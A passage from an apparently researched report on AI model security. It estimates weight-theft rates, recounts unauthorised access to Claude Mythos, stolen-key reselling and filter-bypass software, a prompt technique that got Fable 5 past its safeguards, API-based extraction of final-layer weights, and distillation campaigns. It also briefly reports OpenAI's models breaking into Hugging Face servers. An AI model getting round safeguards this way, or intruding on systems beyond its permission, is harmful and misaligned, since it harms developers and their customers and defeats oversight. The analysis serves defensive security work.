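| Private source code | Several famous leaks, but an unknown number of companies at risk | Unknown | Unknown |
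| Gated downloads | 1 leak in about 10 months across three models | 1.2 | 69% |
| Leading hosted models | No known theft in about 14 lab-years | Probably below 0.21 | Probably below 19% |

The figure for gated downloads is especially fragile because it counts OPT-175B only to January 2023 and AlphaFold 3 only to January 2025. If neither had leaked by December 2026, LLaMA's would be the only leak in almost seven combined years at risk, and the rate would fall from 1.2 to about 0.15 leaks per year.

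The last row leaves out NovelAI, whose hosted image model leaked within two months. Adding NovelAI because of that leak, without adding the small hosts that had none, would bias the rate upwards.

*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that statistical tools can reduce the problem for people who make many predictions at once, but can't solve it for an individual case. A car insurer, for example, can check which ways of grouping drivers best predicted past claims, but nobody can run that check on three leading developers with no known thefts. Their own record is the most relevant of the four, but it is very short.

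### A constant leak rate

Suppose that thefts happen at random, at a constant average rate of r per lab-year. The chance of at least one theft within t lab-years is then:

1 − exp(−rt)

At a rate of 10 percent a year, one developer's chance of at least one theft within five years is 1 − exp(−0.5), or about 39 percent. The chance is below 50 percent because the average of 0.5 thefts over five years includes cases with more than one theft.

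OpenAI has hosted a leading model since about mid-2020, and Anthropic and Google since about early 2023. Together, they had accumulated about 14 lab-years by December 2026 with no publicly known theft of a leading model's weights. OpenAI's own models broke into its systems in July 2026, but nobody has confirmed that they took any weights, so the count remains zero. The start dates are debatable, and the calculations below are illustrations, not forecasts.

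| Leak rate per lab-year | Chance of 14 lab-years without a theft | Chance of at least one theft at three developers in five years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 87% | 14% |
| 5% | 50% | 53% |
| 10% | 25% | 78% |
| 21% | 5% | 96% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| 140%, as for the locked devices | 3 in a billion | Almost 100% |

The 21 percent row comes from the rule of three, a shortcut for estimating how high the rate of an event could plausibly be when it hasn't happened yet. If the true rate were 3/T a year, there would be only about a 5 percent chance of seeing no thefts in T lab-years. With 14 lab-years, that rate is 3/14, or about 21 percent a year, which statisticians call an upper 95 percent bound. The true rate could be higher, but a record with no thefts would then be even less likely.

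Using this bound as a cautious estimate can understate a danger, as Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) show in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*. Smith's newborn daughter, Casey, was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The rule of three puts the test's false-positive rate at no more than 3 in 13,000. Using that upper limit makes a positive result look unreliable and gives Casey only a 1.8 percent chance of having the disorder. With the lower rate that the researchers considered realistic, her chance was 5.3 percent.

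A high estimate of theft can also backfire. A rate of 21 percent implies a 96 percent chance of a theft at at least one of the three developers within five years. Someone could use that figure to argue for better security, but could equally use it to argue that theft is inevitable and developers may as well publish their weights.

### Averaging over the possible rates

Winkler and colleagues recommend considering every plausible rate instead of a single bound. This requires a prior, which is a set of weights for how plausible each rate seemed before the evidence came in. A common choice for people with little to go on is the Jeffreys prior, which weights each rate in proportion to 1/√r. The record then shifts weight towards the rates that fit it best. After k thefts in T lab-years, the chance of at least one theft in the next t lab-years is:

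1 − (T/(T + t))^(k + ½)

For three developers over five years, t is 15, so T/(T + t) is 14/29, or about 0.48. If k is 0, the exponent is ½ and the chance of a theft is about 31 percent. If one theft has already happened without the public noticing, k is 1 and the chance is about 66 percent. With a one-in-four chance of one such hidden theft, the estimate is about 40 percent.

These results depend a good deal on the prior. Here is the same calculation, with no past thefts, under four priors:

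| Prior | Chance of at least one theft at three developers in five years |
|---|---|
| All rates equally plausible | 52% |
| Jeffreys prior | 31% |
| Similar to Jeffreys, but with an average rate of 10% a year | 25% |
| Similar to Jeffreys, but with an average rate of 1% a year | 10% |

This difficulty applies generally to events that haven't happened yet. *Zero-Class Poisson for Rare-Event Studies* (Semkow, 2023) found no acceptable solution in classical statistics for a detector that has counted nothing, and turned to Bayesian methods, which require a prior. Winkler and colleagues give the example of a new contrast agent, which radiologists give patients before a scan. None of the first 167 patients had a serious reaction. The rule of three puts the upper limit on the risk at 1.8 percent, but a prior based on the old agent's known risk puts it at 0.11 percent.

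Engineers have the same problem with parts that have never failed. Atwood and Vaurio (2014), in *Zero failure data*, treat the Jeffreys prior as pessimistic and note that pooling data from similar equipment often gives more accurate results. This depends on the equipment being similar, so pooling game consoles, source code and AI models would bring back the reference class problem.

### Where a constant rate goes wrong

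The 31 percent figure assumes that the public learns of every theft. If it learns of only half, the 14 clean lab-years count as only seven, and the chance of another theft, public or secret, rises to 44 percent. If it learns of one in ten, the chance is 71 percent. As the share that becomes public approaches zero, the calculated chance approaches 100 percent. This happens because the Jeffreys prior allows for very high rates and no evidence is left to rule them out, so it doesn't show that thefts are common.

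The share of thefts that become public is probably high for hobbyists, who tend to post what they steal, and low for intelligence services. According to Faisal, the security reviews that the Financial Times reported in December 2026 put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3 on RAND's scale. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) describes both as below level 3. Level 3 isn't designed to stop state hackers, so we would expect to see no publicly known thefts whether or not a state has stolen a model.

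The formula also treats the three developers as independent, although they may use the same suppliers and software. If every flaw exposed all three at once, their records would count as a single history of about 6.5 years. The chance of at least one theft in the next five years would fall from 31 to 25 percent, but a theft could then involve all three models.

Finally, the rate may change. Leading developers have improved their security since 2020, but their models have also become much more valuable to steal. The chance over five years rises to 44 percent if future thefts are twice as frequent as past ones, and falls to 19 percent if better security halves the rate.

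AI models have also become capable attackers. *AISN #78* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face was autonomous. *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models ran code on 41 of the site's production servers. The 14 lab-years are weak evidence about how well developers will withstand such attacks, because most of them passed before models could do this.

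Denuvo's history shows that a rate can change suddenly. A forecast made in late 2025 from the previous five years of data would have been badly wrong within months.

One alternative to assuming a constant rate is to forecast defences and attackers separately. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025) did this for *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, by estimating the future security levels of leading AI projects and how good AI will become at hacking. This approach can allow for change over time, but it needs more assumptions, which there is little data to test.

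### How much the number of people with access matters

A constant rate also hides something a developer can control, which is how many people can reach the weights. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, built a model that includes this number. He wanted to show that huge conspiracies, such as a faked Moon landing, would soon come to light. If N people know a secret and each has a chance p of exposing it in a given year, his leak rate is:

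1 − (1 − p)^N

When the result is small, it is close to N times p, so doubling the number of people roughly doubles the rate.

Grimes estimated p from three real scandals. He assumed that each secret had at least a 50 percent chance of coming out by the time it did, and solved for p.

| Scandal | People counted | Years until exposure | Estimated p |
|---|---|---|---|
| US surveillance of internet users (PRISM) | 30,000 | 6 | 4.1 in a million |
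| Tuskegee study, which left men with syphilis untreated | 6,700 | 25 | 4.2 in a million |
| Unsound forensic work at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 245 in a million |

The highest estimate of p is about 60 times the lowest, so the model is nearly useless for setting an exact limit on access. A developer that wants to keep the chance of an insider leak below 5 percent over five years could give about 2,500 people access to the weights if the lowest estimate is right, but only 42 if the highest is.

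Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, also questioned the estimates themselves. He pointed out that the PRISM figure counts the whole staff of the NSA, including janitors, when perhaps only hundreds or even tens of people knew. Grimes deliberately chose high numbers to be generous to the conspirators, which makes p too low. But he also had no data on secrets that never came out, which probably makes p too high, and nobody knows which error is larger.

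Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, adds that the three scandals are too different to support a general rate. The Tuskegee researchers, for example, published their work in medical journals. Hagen also responds to the philosopher M Dentith's objection that none of the three whistleblowers had taken part in the conspiracy he exposed. Hagen replies that all three worked inside the institutions involved, so what matters is how many people are in a position to find out. For an AI developer, those people would include administrators and contractors who could get at the weights, as well as staff with official permission.

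Grimes's original paper also contained a mathematical error that matters for any company that reduces access over time. A reader, nmrqip (2016), noted in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* that in some of the graphs, the chance that a secret had already come out fell as conspirators died, which is impossible because a leaked secret can't become private again. Grimes (2016) fixed this in *Correction* by adding up the leak rate over the whole period. His main conclusions didn't change, because they assumed a constant number of people.

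Suppose 1,000 people have access to a model's weights for a year, and the developer then cuts the list to 50 for four more years. With the highest value of p, the corrected formula gives a 23 percent chance of a leak over the five years. The original formula counts only the final 50 people and gives 6 percent. Developers therefore gain most by restricting access before a model is finished.

The model still leaves out break-ins by outsiders. It also assumes that one person can easily carry out a leak, which is more realistic for a developer's know-how than for terabytes of weights.

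### What forecasters have estimated

Forecasters can consider several reference classes at once, but few have tried to predict thefts of model weights. On Manifold, people can bet on whether a major developer will disclose, by the end of 2026, that hackers got hold of a model's weights. Metaculus has a broader question on whether the weights of any AI system developed by a frontier AI lab will be stolen or leaked before January 1, 2030.

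| Event | Site and date | Forecasters | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major developer announces a theft of weights before 2027 | Manifold, 9 May 2026 | 36 | 41% |
| Theft or leak of any frontier developer's weights before 2030 | Metaculus, 28 December 2024 | 6 | No clear group forecast |
| Confirmation before 2027 that OpenAI's models took weights in the July 2026 incident | Metaculus, 9 September 2026 | 14 | 7% |
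| Public attribution of a theft of weights to a Russian actor before 2030 | Manifold, December 2025 | 3 | 50% |
| Leak of AlphaFold 3 by 31 January 2025 | Manifold, 15 December 2024 | 4 | 75% |
| The same leak | Manifold, 10 January 2025 | 6 | 11% |
| Leak or hack of OPT-175B by 2023 | Metaculus, final forecast | 57 | 1% |

The 41 percent forecast is surprisingly high for such a narrow event. Meta AI, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic would have to disclose a cyberattack and say it believes the attackers stole a proprietary model's weights. With less than eight months left, the constant-rate model with the Jeffreys prior gives about 9 percent for four developers. An earlier theft would also count if it happened after the market opened and was disclosed in time, but that seems unlikely to explain the whole difference.

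Two automated accounts trading in the market thought the price was too high and estimated the probability at 18 and 25 percent. One argued that companies have every incentive to play down a breach or keep it quiet. One of the accounts moved the price from 43.3 to 39.6 percent with a single small trade, so the forecast is easy to shift.

The AlphaFold 3 market's forecast fell from 75 to 11 percent in less than four weeks, with no more than six traders, which shows how unstable forecasts from such small groups can be. The OPT-175B forecast came from far more people and proved right, but it covered only eight months. None of these forecasts is good enough to replace the calculation from the developers' own record.

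### What 14 clean lab-years can show

The public record is long enough to rule out some high rates of theft. If thieves stole and published leading developers' weights as often as hackers broke the locks on game consoles, 14 lab-years without a known theft would be almost impossible. Even at a rate of 50 percent a year, there would be only about a one in a thousand chance of seeing no known thefts over that period. People who argue that hosted models will leak quickly because hackers break copy protection quickly are using the wrong reference class, at least for thefts that become public.

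But the record is too limited to show whether the theft rate is 1 percent or 10 percent per developer per year. Either rate could easily have produced 14 lab-years with no recorded theft. Over the next five years, the chance of a theft at one or more of the three developers would be 14 percent at the lower rate and 78 percent at the higher one. The record also can't support any particular figure for secret theft by states, which would require evidence from inside the developers or from intelligence agencies.

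More years of data will improve the estimate only slowly. If all three developers go another five years without a theft, the upper bound will fall from 21 percent to about 10 percent a year. Lowering it to 1 percent would take about 300 lab-years without a theft, which the three developers would not reach until the 2120s.

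## Can people use a hosted model without permission?

In 14 lab-years, there has been no known theft of model weights. But people have repeatedly used hosted models without permission in those same years, and all they needed was a working login or a way to impersonate someone who had one.

### How an online group reached Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and withheld it from the public because of its hacking ability. In the company's tests, the model had found thousands of zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's makers) and written working attacks that exploited them. According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*, Anthropic gave access to 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to around 40 other organisations. The programme, called Project Glasswing,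 was meant to let them find and fix flaws before attackers had a comparable tool.

Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using Mythos since the day of the announcement. Bloomberg relied on documents and one anonymous source who feared reprisal. The group also gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration.

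One member of the group worked for a contractor to Anthropic. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the group then guessed where the model was hosted, using information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training company. Nothing in the published accounts suggests anyone needed an advanced hacking technique. Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic’s Mythos before CISA did* reports that CISA, the US agency responsible for protecting critical computer systems, didn't have access to the model at the time.

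Anthropic has confirmed much less than Bloomberg reported.

| Question | Bloomberg's report | Anthropic's account |
|---|---|---|
| Did outsiders use the model? | Yes, a handful of people | At first, that it was investigating; a week later, that it had revoked the access |
| When did they start? | 7 April | Its first statement gave no date |
| How did they get in? | A contractor's access and a guess about the model's location | The report concerned "one of our third-party vendor environments" |
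| What did they use it for? | Simple websites, and no cyberattacks | Its first statement didn't say |
| Did they reach anything else? | A member claimed access to other unreleased models | No evidence of effects beyond the vendor's environment |

The group still had access when Bloomberg published its story on 21 April. Anthropic had revoked it by 28 April and reported no other access problems, according to *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a bulletin from Cal-CSIC, California's state cybersecurity centre. The group therefore had the model for 14 to 21 days. The bulletin puts the number of intruders at three. It is second-hand and gets the launch date wrong by a week, but it is the clearest public account of how the incident ended.

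Jake Williams, a security specialist quoted in IANS's *Unauthorized Users Have Already Gained Access to Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026), criticised Anthropic for not detecting the group on its own. He argued that if Mythos were as dangerous as the company implied, it would be "wildly irresponsible" not to have excellent monitoring. Anthropic's first statement referred to "a report", which is consistent with the company learning of the access from someone else but doesn't prove it. Partners had Mythos for security work, so requests for simple websites might have stood out. But the requests came through a legitimate vendor, and could plausibly have looked like its staff trying out the model.

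David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access, which made a breach almost inevitable. At the highest rate that Grimes estimated from past scandals, a group of 2,000 people would take about two years on average to have a first breach, but Mythos was breached in less than a day. One case that became news because it went wrong can't establish a rate, but people probably need much less courage to let friends try a new model than to expose a scandal. A limit on access may therefore be strict enough to keep a secret but not to stop people from sharing logins.

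Lindner also inferred that China must already have had access if a random forum did. That was a guess, but in June *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that the White House suspected that a China-linked group had used Mythos. The report relies on one unnamed person and doesn't identify the group or explain how it got in. Anthropic said that officials had not raised the matter in talks about the export controls. The forum group may be known only because it wanted attention, since a careful intruder would have had no reason to give a journalist a demonstration.

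### Stolen keys and resold accounts

Most unauthorised use involves models that are already on general sale. The intruder wants to avoid paying, hide behind someone else's name, or get around a ban, and usually does so with a stolen API key. Programmers sometimes leave keys in code they publish, and criminals collect them.

Sysdig, the cloud security company that coined the term LLMjacking, estimated in May 2024 that a thief could run up more than $46,000 a day in charges on one victim's account. Later that year it raised the estimate to more than $100,000 a day because newer models cost more to use. Both are upper limits that assume the thief uses as much as the account allows. These thefts tend to come to light because the customer is billed for the charges.

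Microsoft's case against a group it calls Storm-2139 shows how the resale business works. In July 2024 Microsoft noticed that someone was using customers' keys to make images that broke its rules. It sued ten unnamed people in a federal court in Virginia that December, and the case became public in January 2025. According to Microsoft, the group collected keys from paying customers of its Azure OpenAI Service, built software to get around the service's filters, and sold access to others, some of whom made sexual images of celebrities.

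Microsoft cancelled the stolen keys, which takes moments, and obtained a court order to seize a website the group relied on. It took about seven months to identify the people behind the scheme, and in February 2025 it named four alleged developers, who lived in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Cancelling the keys and identifying those people could not retrieve the images.

Resellers also provide access to models in countries where the developers don't offer them. Anthropic prohibits the use of its products from within China, but in February 2026 it described proxy services that resold access to Claude there. These services pass their customers' requests through large numbers of accounts opened under false pretences. One network ran more than 20,000 such accounts at once. Some customers used services of this kind to train rival models. When Anthropic bans an account, the reseller replaces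 it for little more than the price of signing up.

Shared accounts are even harder to police. If a customer in a permitted country lends a login to a colleague abroad, the login is genuine and the account is paid for. The developer can look for odd patterns, such as one account used on two continents within an hour, but modest sharing looks much like heavy use by one customer.

### Pay television and streaming passwords

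Television companies have dealt with the same problem for decades, and some of them recovered well. Satellite broadcasters gave each subscriber a smart card that unlocked the channels they had paid for, and pirates sold altered cards that unlocked everything. In January 2001, a week before the Super Bowl, the American broadcaster DirecTV sent out a signal to disable the altered cards. Hackers themselves estimated that it disabled nearly all the cards of the most popular type. Pirates soon found ways to repair some of them, and DirecTV ended most of the piracy only after replacing its customers' cards with a newer model.

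Netflix had a milder version of the problem. It estimated in 2022 that more than 100 million households were watching on someone else's account. In 2023 it began charging for account sharing in most of its markets, and its subscriber count rose from about 232 million in March to 260 million by the end of the year. Other things contributed to that growth, but the crackdown didn't cause a net loss of subscribers.

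Both companies could recover because they sold something people wanted to keep receiving. A viewer whose card stopped working had already seen last week's match but couldn't watch the next one. Cutting off access to an AI model works equally well against someone who needs it every day, such as a spammer or a reseller, but does much less against someone who needed only one answer.

### Switching off Claude Fable 5

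The US government's action in June 2026 was an unusually public test of the power to withdraw access to a hosted model. On 9 June Anthropic had released two versions of the same underlying model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to trusted Glasswing partners.

Three days later, Anthropic received an order barring all foreign nationals from both versions. The order applied inside and outside the United States and included Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so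 it shut off both versions for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to prompt Fable 5 past its safeguards. The model identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that this revealed no special danger, because every other model the company tested could produce the same demonstration, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. But David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, alleged that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had dismissed the problem and refused to fix it.

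Anthropic was not a neutral judge of its own product. But if its tests were right, the suspension removed little danger, because anyone could get the same help from a model that was still on sale.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a limited group. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that this group consisted of over 100 US companies and federal agencies. The government lifted its controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned the next day. The Next Web’s *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that Anthropic promised in exchange to look for security problems itself, tell the government about malicious use and contribute to standards for later models.

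Anthropic also added a filter that blocks the Amazon researchers' technique more than 99 percent of the time and sends blocked requests to a less capable model. The filter also blocks harmless coding requests more often. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that within days some users complained of worse performance.

The episode shows how quickly a developer can withdraw a hosted model. On the day the order arrived, Anthropic disabled a product that it described as deployed to "hundreds of millions of people". No publisher of discs or downloadable games could have done that, and neither could the developer of an open-weight model. Anthropic could also bring the model back with different safeguards, which every user had to accept.

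The targeting worked much less well. The government wanted to exclude foreigners, but Anthropic had to exclude everyone, although some early testers kept access to the older preview. A host controls accounts, and an account is weak evidence of who is using it. Resellers and the forum group exploited the same weakness.

Cost also makes developers reluctant to use this power. Paying customers go to competitors when a model is frozen, so a developer that only suspects misuse has a strong reason to wait for better evidence. Bove cites a Politico report that Anthropic had resisted requests to take Fable off the market voluntarily.

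### Why a few days' delay can be too long

Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 after it had been on sale for three days. People kept any code or advice they had already obtained from it. How much this matters depends on whether the harm builds up with use or comes from a single success.

A stolen key is mostly the first kind of problem. At Sysdig's upper estimate of $46,000 a day, a thief could cost the customer $644,000 in two weeks. Catching the thief after one day would avoid 93 percent of that loss.

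The odds are worse for a model that can help someone cause a disaster, because one success is enough. Suppose an intruder makes 50 attempts a day to get a working attack, and each has an independent 1 percent chance of success. After n attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

| Time until the developer cuts off access | Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 2 | 2% |
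| 1 day | 50 | 39% |
| 1 week | 350 | 97% |
| 2 weeks | 700 | 99.9% |

The numbers are invented, but the pattern holds for any task that an intruder can keep retrying. Detecting the intruder after one week instead of two would halve the bill for a stolen key but barely change the chance of a disaster. To reduce that chance much, the developer would have to detect the intruder within hours. The Mythos group had access for at least two weeks, and the outcome was harmless because its members wanted to build websites.

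Filters that block a dangerous request before the model answers can work even if nobody has detected the intruder. But the most restricted models tend to have the fewest filters, because their approved users need the dangerous abilities for legitimate work. Someone who gains a Glasswing partner's access to Mythos 5 also avoids many of the safeguards on Fable 5. Checks on who is using the model therefore matter most for the restricted version, and in April those checks failed on the first day.

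Records of use can help a developer limit the damage after unauthorized access. Anthropic requires customer data for Fable 5 to be kept for 30 days, partly so that it can study attempts to get around the safeguards. Records kept for that long would have covered the whole Mythos Preview incident. A developer that promises a business customer to keep no data can't review that customer's past use in this way.

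If an intruder used the model for hacking, checking the logs afterwards can help undo some of the harm. A developer that can see which flaws the intruder found can warn the makers of the software, and an attack that relies on a flaw stops working on every computer that installs the fix. Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find and patch 271 flaws in its Firefox browser within about two weeks of the model's announcement. There is no equivalent fix for instructions for making a pathogen. A developer that found them in its logs could close the account and alert the authorities, but the intruder would still have the instructions.

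## Can a model's abilities be copied from its answers?

Companies can reverse engineer a rival's product by buying it, taking it apart and building something similar. A customer can't take apart a hosted model, but can ask it millions of questions. A rival could use the answers to try to recover the model's weights, or to train a new model that behaves in much the same way. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2025) treats these as separate kinds of attack. Researchers have recovered only a very small fraction of any commercial language model's weights from its answers, but AI companies routinely train models on other models' answers.

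### Recovering weights from output scores

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it computes a list of h numbers, where h is the model's width, and multiplies the list by a table of weights called the final layer. This gives a score for each of the l tokens in the model's vocabulary:

z = Wg

Here g is the list of h numbers, W is the final layer and z is the list of l scores. The vocabulary is much larger than the width. The largest LLaMA model, for example, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a width of 8,192.

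In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used this mismatch between width and vocabulary size to extract part of several OpenAI models. In a tiny model with a width of 2 and a vocabulary of 5, for example, each answer is a list of five scores, made by mixing the same two columns of W in different proportions. Once a customer has two lists that aren't multiples of each other, every later list is a combination of them. So the customer can find a model's width by counting how many lists they can collect before every new one is a combination of earlier ones. For the open-weight model Pythia-1.4B, the count stopped rising at 2,048, the model's true width.

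The customer can also use the same lists to recover the final layer, but only as W multiplied by an unknown h-by-h table, because many different sets of columns can produce the same mixtures.

Commercial APIs didn't show all the scores. OpenAI's API gave probabilities for the five most likely tokens, but it also let customers raise the score of any token. Carlini and colleagues pushed four tokens at a time into the top five and compared them with a fifth whose score they didn't change. At that rate, getting every score for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens takes 25,000 requests.

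These requests were cheap because they were very short. Extracting the final layer cost $4 for ada and $12 for babbage, two small OpenAI models. Finding the width of the larger gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct cost about $200. Carlini and colleagues estimated that extracting its final layer would cost about $2,000, but did not do it. OpenAI had given permission for the tests and confirmed the widths were correct. OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive.

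The final layer is a small part of a large model. In the largest LLaMA, it has 8,192 × 32,000 weights, or about 262 million out of 65 billion (0.4 percent). The model cannot run on those weights alone. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extract the earlier layers, where the calculations are no longer simple multiplications.

Later work has mostly helped explain why the method stops there. In *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*, Khilar (2026) built a toy model in which 1,792 of the 2,048 weights in one part of a lower layer could change without affecting any output, so no number of questions could determine them. A thief wouldn't need to recover those exact weights, however, because different weights that gave identical answers would be just as useful.

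Other results depend on conditions that a real customer wouldn't have. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (2026) analyses how to recover the weights of attention, a central component of language models, but only in a simplified setting with no immediate practical use. The experiments in *Extraction meets Distillation* (2026) relied on privileged information, including the true weights of earlier layers. According to *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access* (Nie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), Golowich and colleagues proved in 2025 that an efficient algorithm can learn certain models from their complete output probabilities. Most commercial APIs, however, show only the top few probabilities.

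### How distillation works

A rival doesn't need the original weights if it can train its own model to do the same things. In distillation, developers call the model that answers the questions the teacher and the model that learns from them the student. The process usually goes like this:

1. The developer writes or collects prompts that exercise the ability it wants, such as solving maths problems or fixing software.
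2. It sends them to the teacher and saves the answers, along with any reasoning the teacher shows.
3. It discards bad answers, for example by checking the maths or running the code.
4. It trains the student to predict the remaining answers, token by token.
5. It often continues with reinforcement learning, in which the student attempts many problems and training makes its successful methods more likely.

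In January 2025, DeepSeek openly copied abilities from its own model, R1, into smaller models. *The Trace Is the Teacher* (TheSequence, 2026) describes how DeepSeek had R1 write about 800,000 worked solutions, filtered them, and trained several smaller Qwen and Llama models on them. DeepSeek did not use reinforcement learning on the smaller models.

Reinforcement learning makes distillation more useful to a copier. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) found that small models trained on maths problems did better with distillation followed by reinforcement learning than with either method alone. Reinforcement learning has nothing to reward if the student model never solves a problem. If distillation raises the student's success rate to one attempt in 50, further training can make that success reliable. The copier therefore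 only needs answers good enough to get the student solving some problems, not good enough to produce a finished model.

### How much ability the answers carry

Nie and colleagues measured how much of a teacher model's ability a student model could pick up from different kinds of output. They trained a small Qwen model on school maths, raising its accuracy on a standard test from 4.0 to 44.6 percent. They then tried to pass this gain on to a fresh copy of the original model. The accuracy figures below are calculated from the shares of the gain they reported.

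| What the student learned from | Share of the gain recovered | Student's approximate accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The highest scores for each token | 12% | 9% |
| All the scores for each token | 56% | 27% |
| The teacher's written solutions | 96% | 43% |

OpenAI and Google protected the final layer by restricting access to scores, but they continued to sell the material most useful for copying, written solutions, because that is what customers pay for. Nie and colleagues found that student models trained on the teacher's written output matched the teacher on a programming task, too.

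The 96 percent figure probably doesn't apply to copying a leading model. The teacher and student started out identical, and the teacher's advantage came from one short round of training on one kind of problem. Someone copying Claude or GPT would start with a different model, which would have far more to learn.

There is no good estimate of how much each additional answer from a leading model helps a rival, but published projects show roughly how many answers are used. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages for a Qwen model with 72 billion weights. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, describes this project and several like it. *How distillation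 is used today*, by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, puts the usual number of prompts for a full-scale model at around a million.

Lambert argues that distillation is only the start of a long process. Developers still have to generate and filter more data and do extensive reinforcement learning, which now accounts for a larger share of a model's final performance. Training on the strongest model's answers often doesn't give the best results, and developers of open models have struggled to use the newest models this way. He thinks distillation helps most when a developer enters a field where it is far behind, such as advanced physics, and that its overall contribution is shrinking.

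### The campaigns against Claude and other American models

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude. Many of the accounts belonged to resellers.

| Company | Exchanges | What it wanted, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Programming and the use of software tools |
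| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, tool use, programming, data analysis, operating a computer and interpreting images |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, and replies to political questions that would satisfy censors |

This averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily match. Anthropic said it found the campaigns by looking across accounts for patterns such as shared payment methods, synchronised timing and thousands of variations on the same prompt. It linked the campaigns to the companies through internet addresses and other technical data, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Anthropic competes with these companies, and outsiders can't check its conclusions because it has not published the underlying records.

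Judging by their size, the three campaigns probably differed in importance. DeepSeek collected 150,000 exchanges, less than a fifth of the number of solutions (800,000) it had generated with its own R1. Lambert thinks such small amounts were probably used to start up an internal model or run a minor experiment. MiniMax collected 13 million exchanges, although a single training example can take several. If a programming task takes 20 exchanges, MiniMax's would cover 650,000 tasks, which is close to Lambert's figure for a full-scale model.

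Anthropic caught MiniMax before MiniMax had released the model it was training. This let Anthropic study the campaign, but it could not recover the answers MiniMax had already collected. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its requests to the new model within 24 hours. Copying can therefore begin almost as soon as a model goes on general sale.

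The accusations grew over the year. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, including one distillation case that involved a Fable or Mythos-class model. ThePrint reports that by then Anthropic had disrupted campaigns by seven China-based developers and linked the largest campaign to Alibaba.

The US agencies' advisory that month named Alibaba, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot AI, StepFun and Z.AI. The six companies had extracted billions of tokens over millions of interactions since at least late 2024, according to MeriTalk. The agencies called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy, CyberScoop reports.

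People who copy models particularly want the reasoning a model produces before it answers. Developers now hide most of this reasoning. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) reported in October that researchers at Xint had found a flaw at OpenAI that let them move it from one model to another. This could make distillation cheaper.

### Is it theft, and how much does it explain?

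According to Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), developers of leading models use distillation widely, often to make a smaller version of a model they already own. Anthropic also calls distillation legitimate when developers apply it to their own models. It objects to false identities, broken terms of service and competitors' use of its models' answers.

The law on distillation is much less clear than the accusations suggest. CyberScoop reports that the US government has accused Chinese companies of distilling models illegally, while AsiaOne states that distillation is not illegal. Both could be right, because the method may be lawful even if someone uses it unlawfully. OpenAI and Anthropic contractually restrict using their models' output to build competing systems, but breaking a contract is different from stealing property.

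At talks in Chengdu in July, American officials warned that some of the activity could amount to intellectual property theft. Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against theft but made no firm commitments, according to a US official who spoke to Reuters.

The US government could act without waiting for a court to settle the question. An article in Just Security argues that technical defences have proved insufficient and proposes trade blacklists and financial sanctions, which the government would tighten in stages. These might deter a large company with foreign customers, but would do less to stop a small one that can hide behind a reseller.

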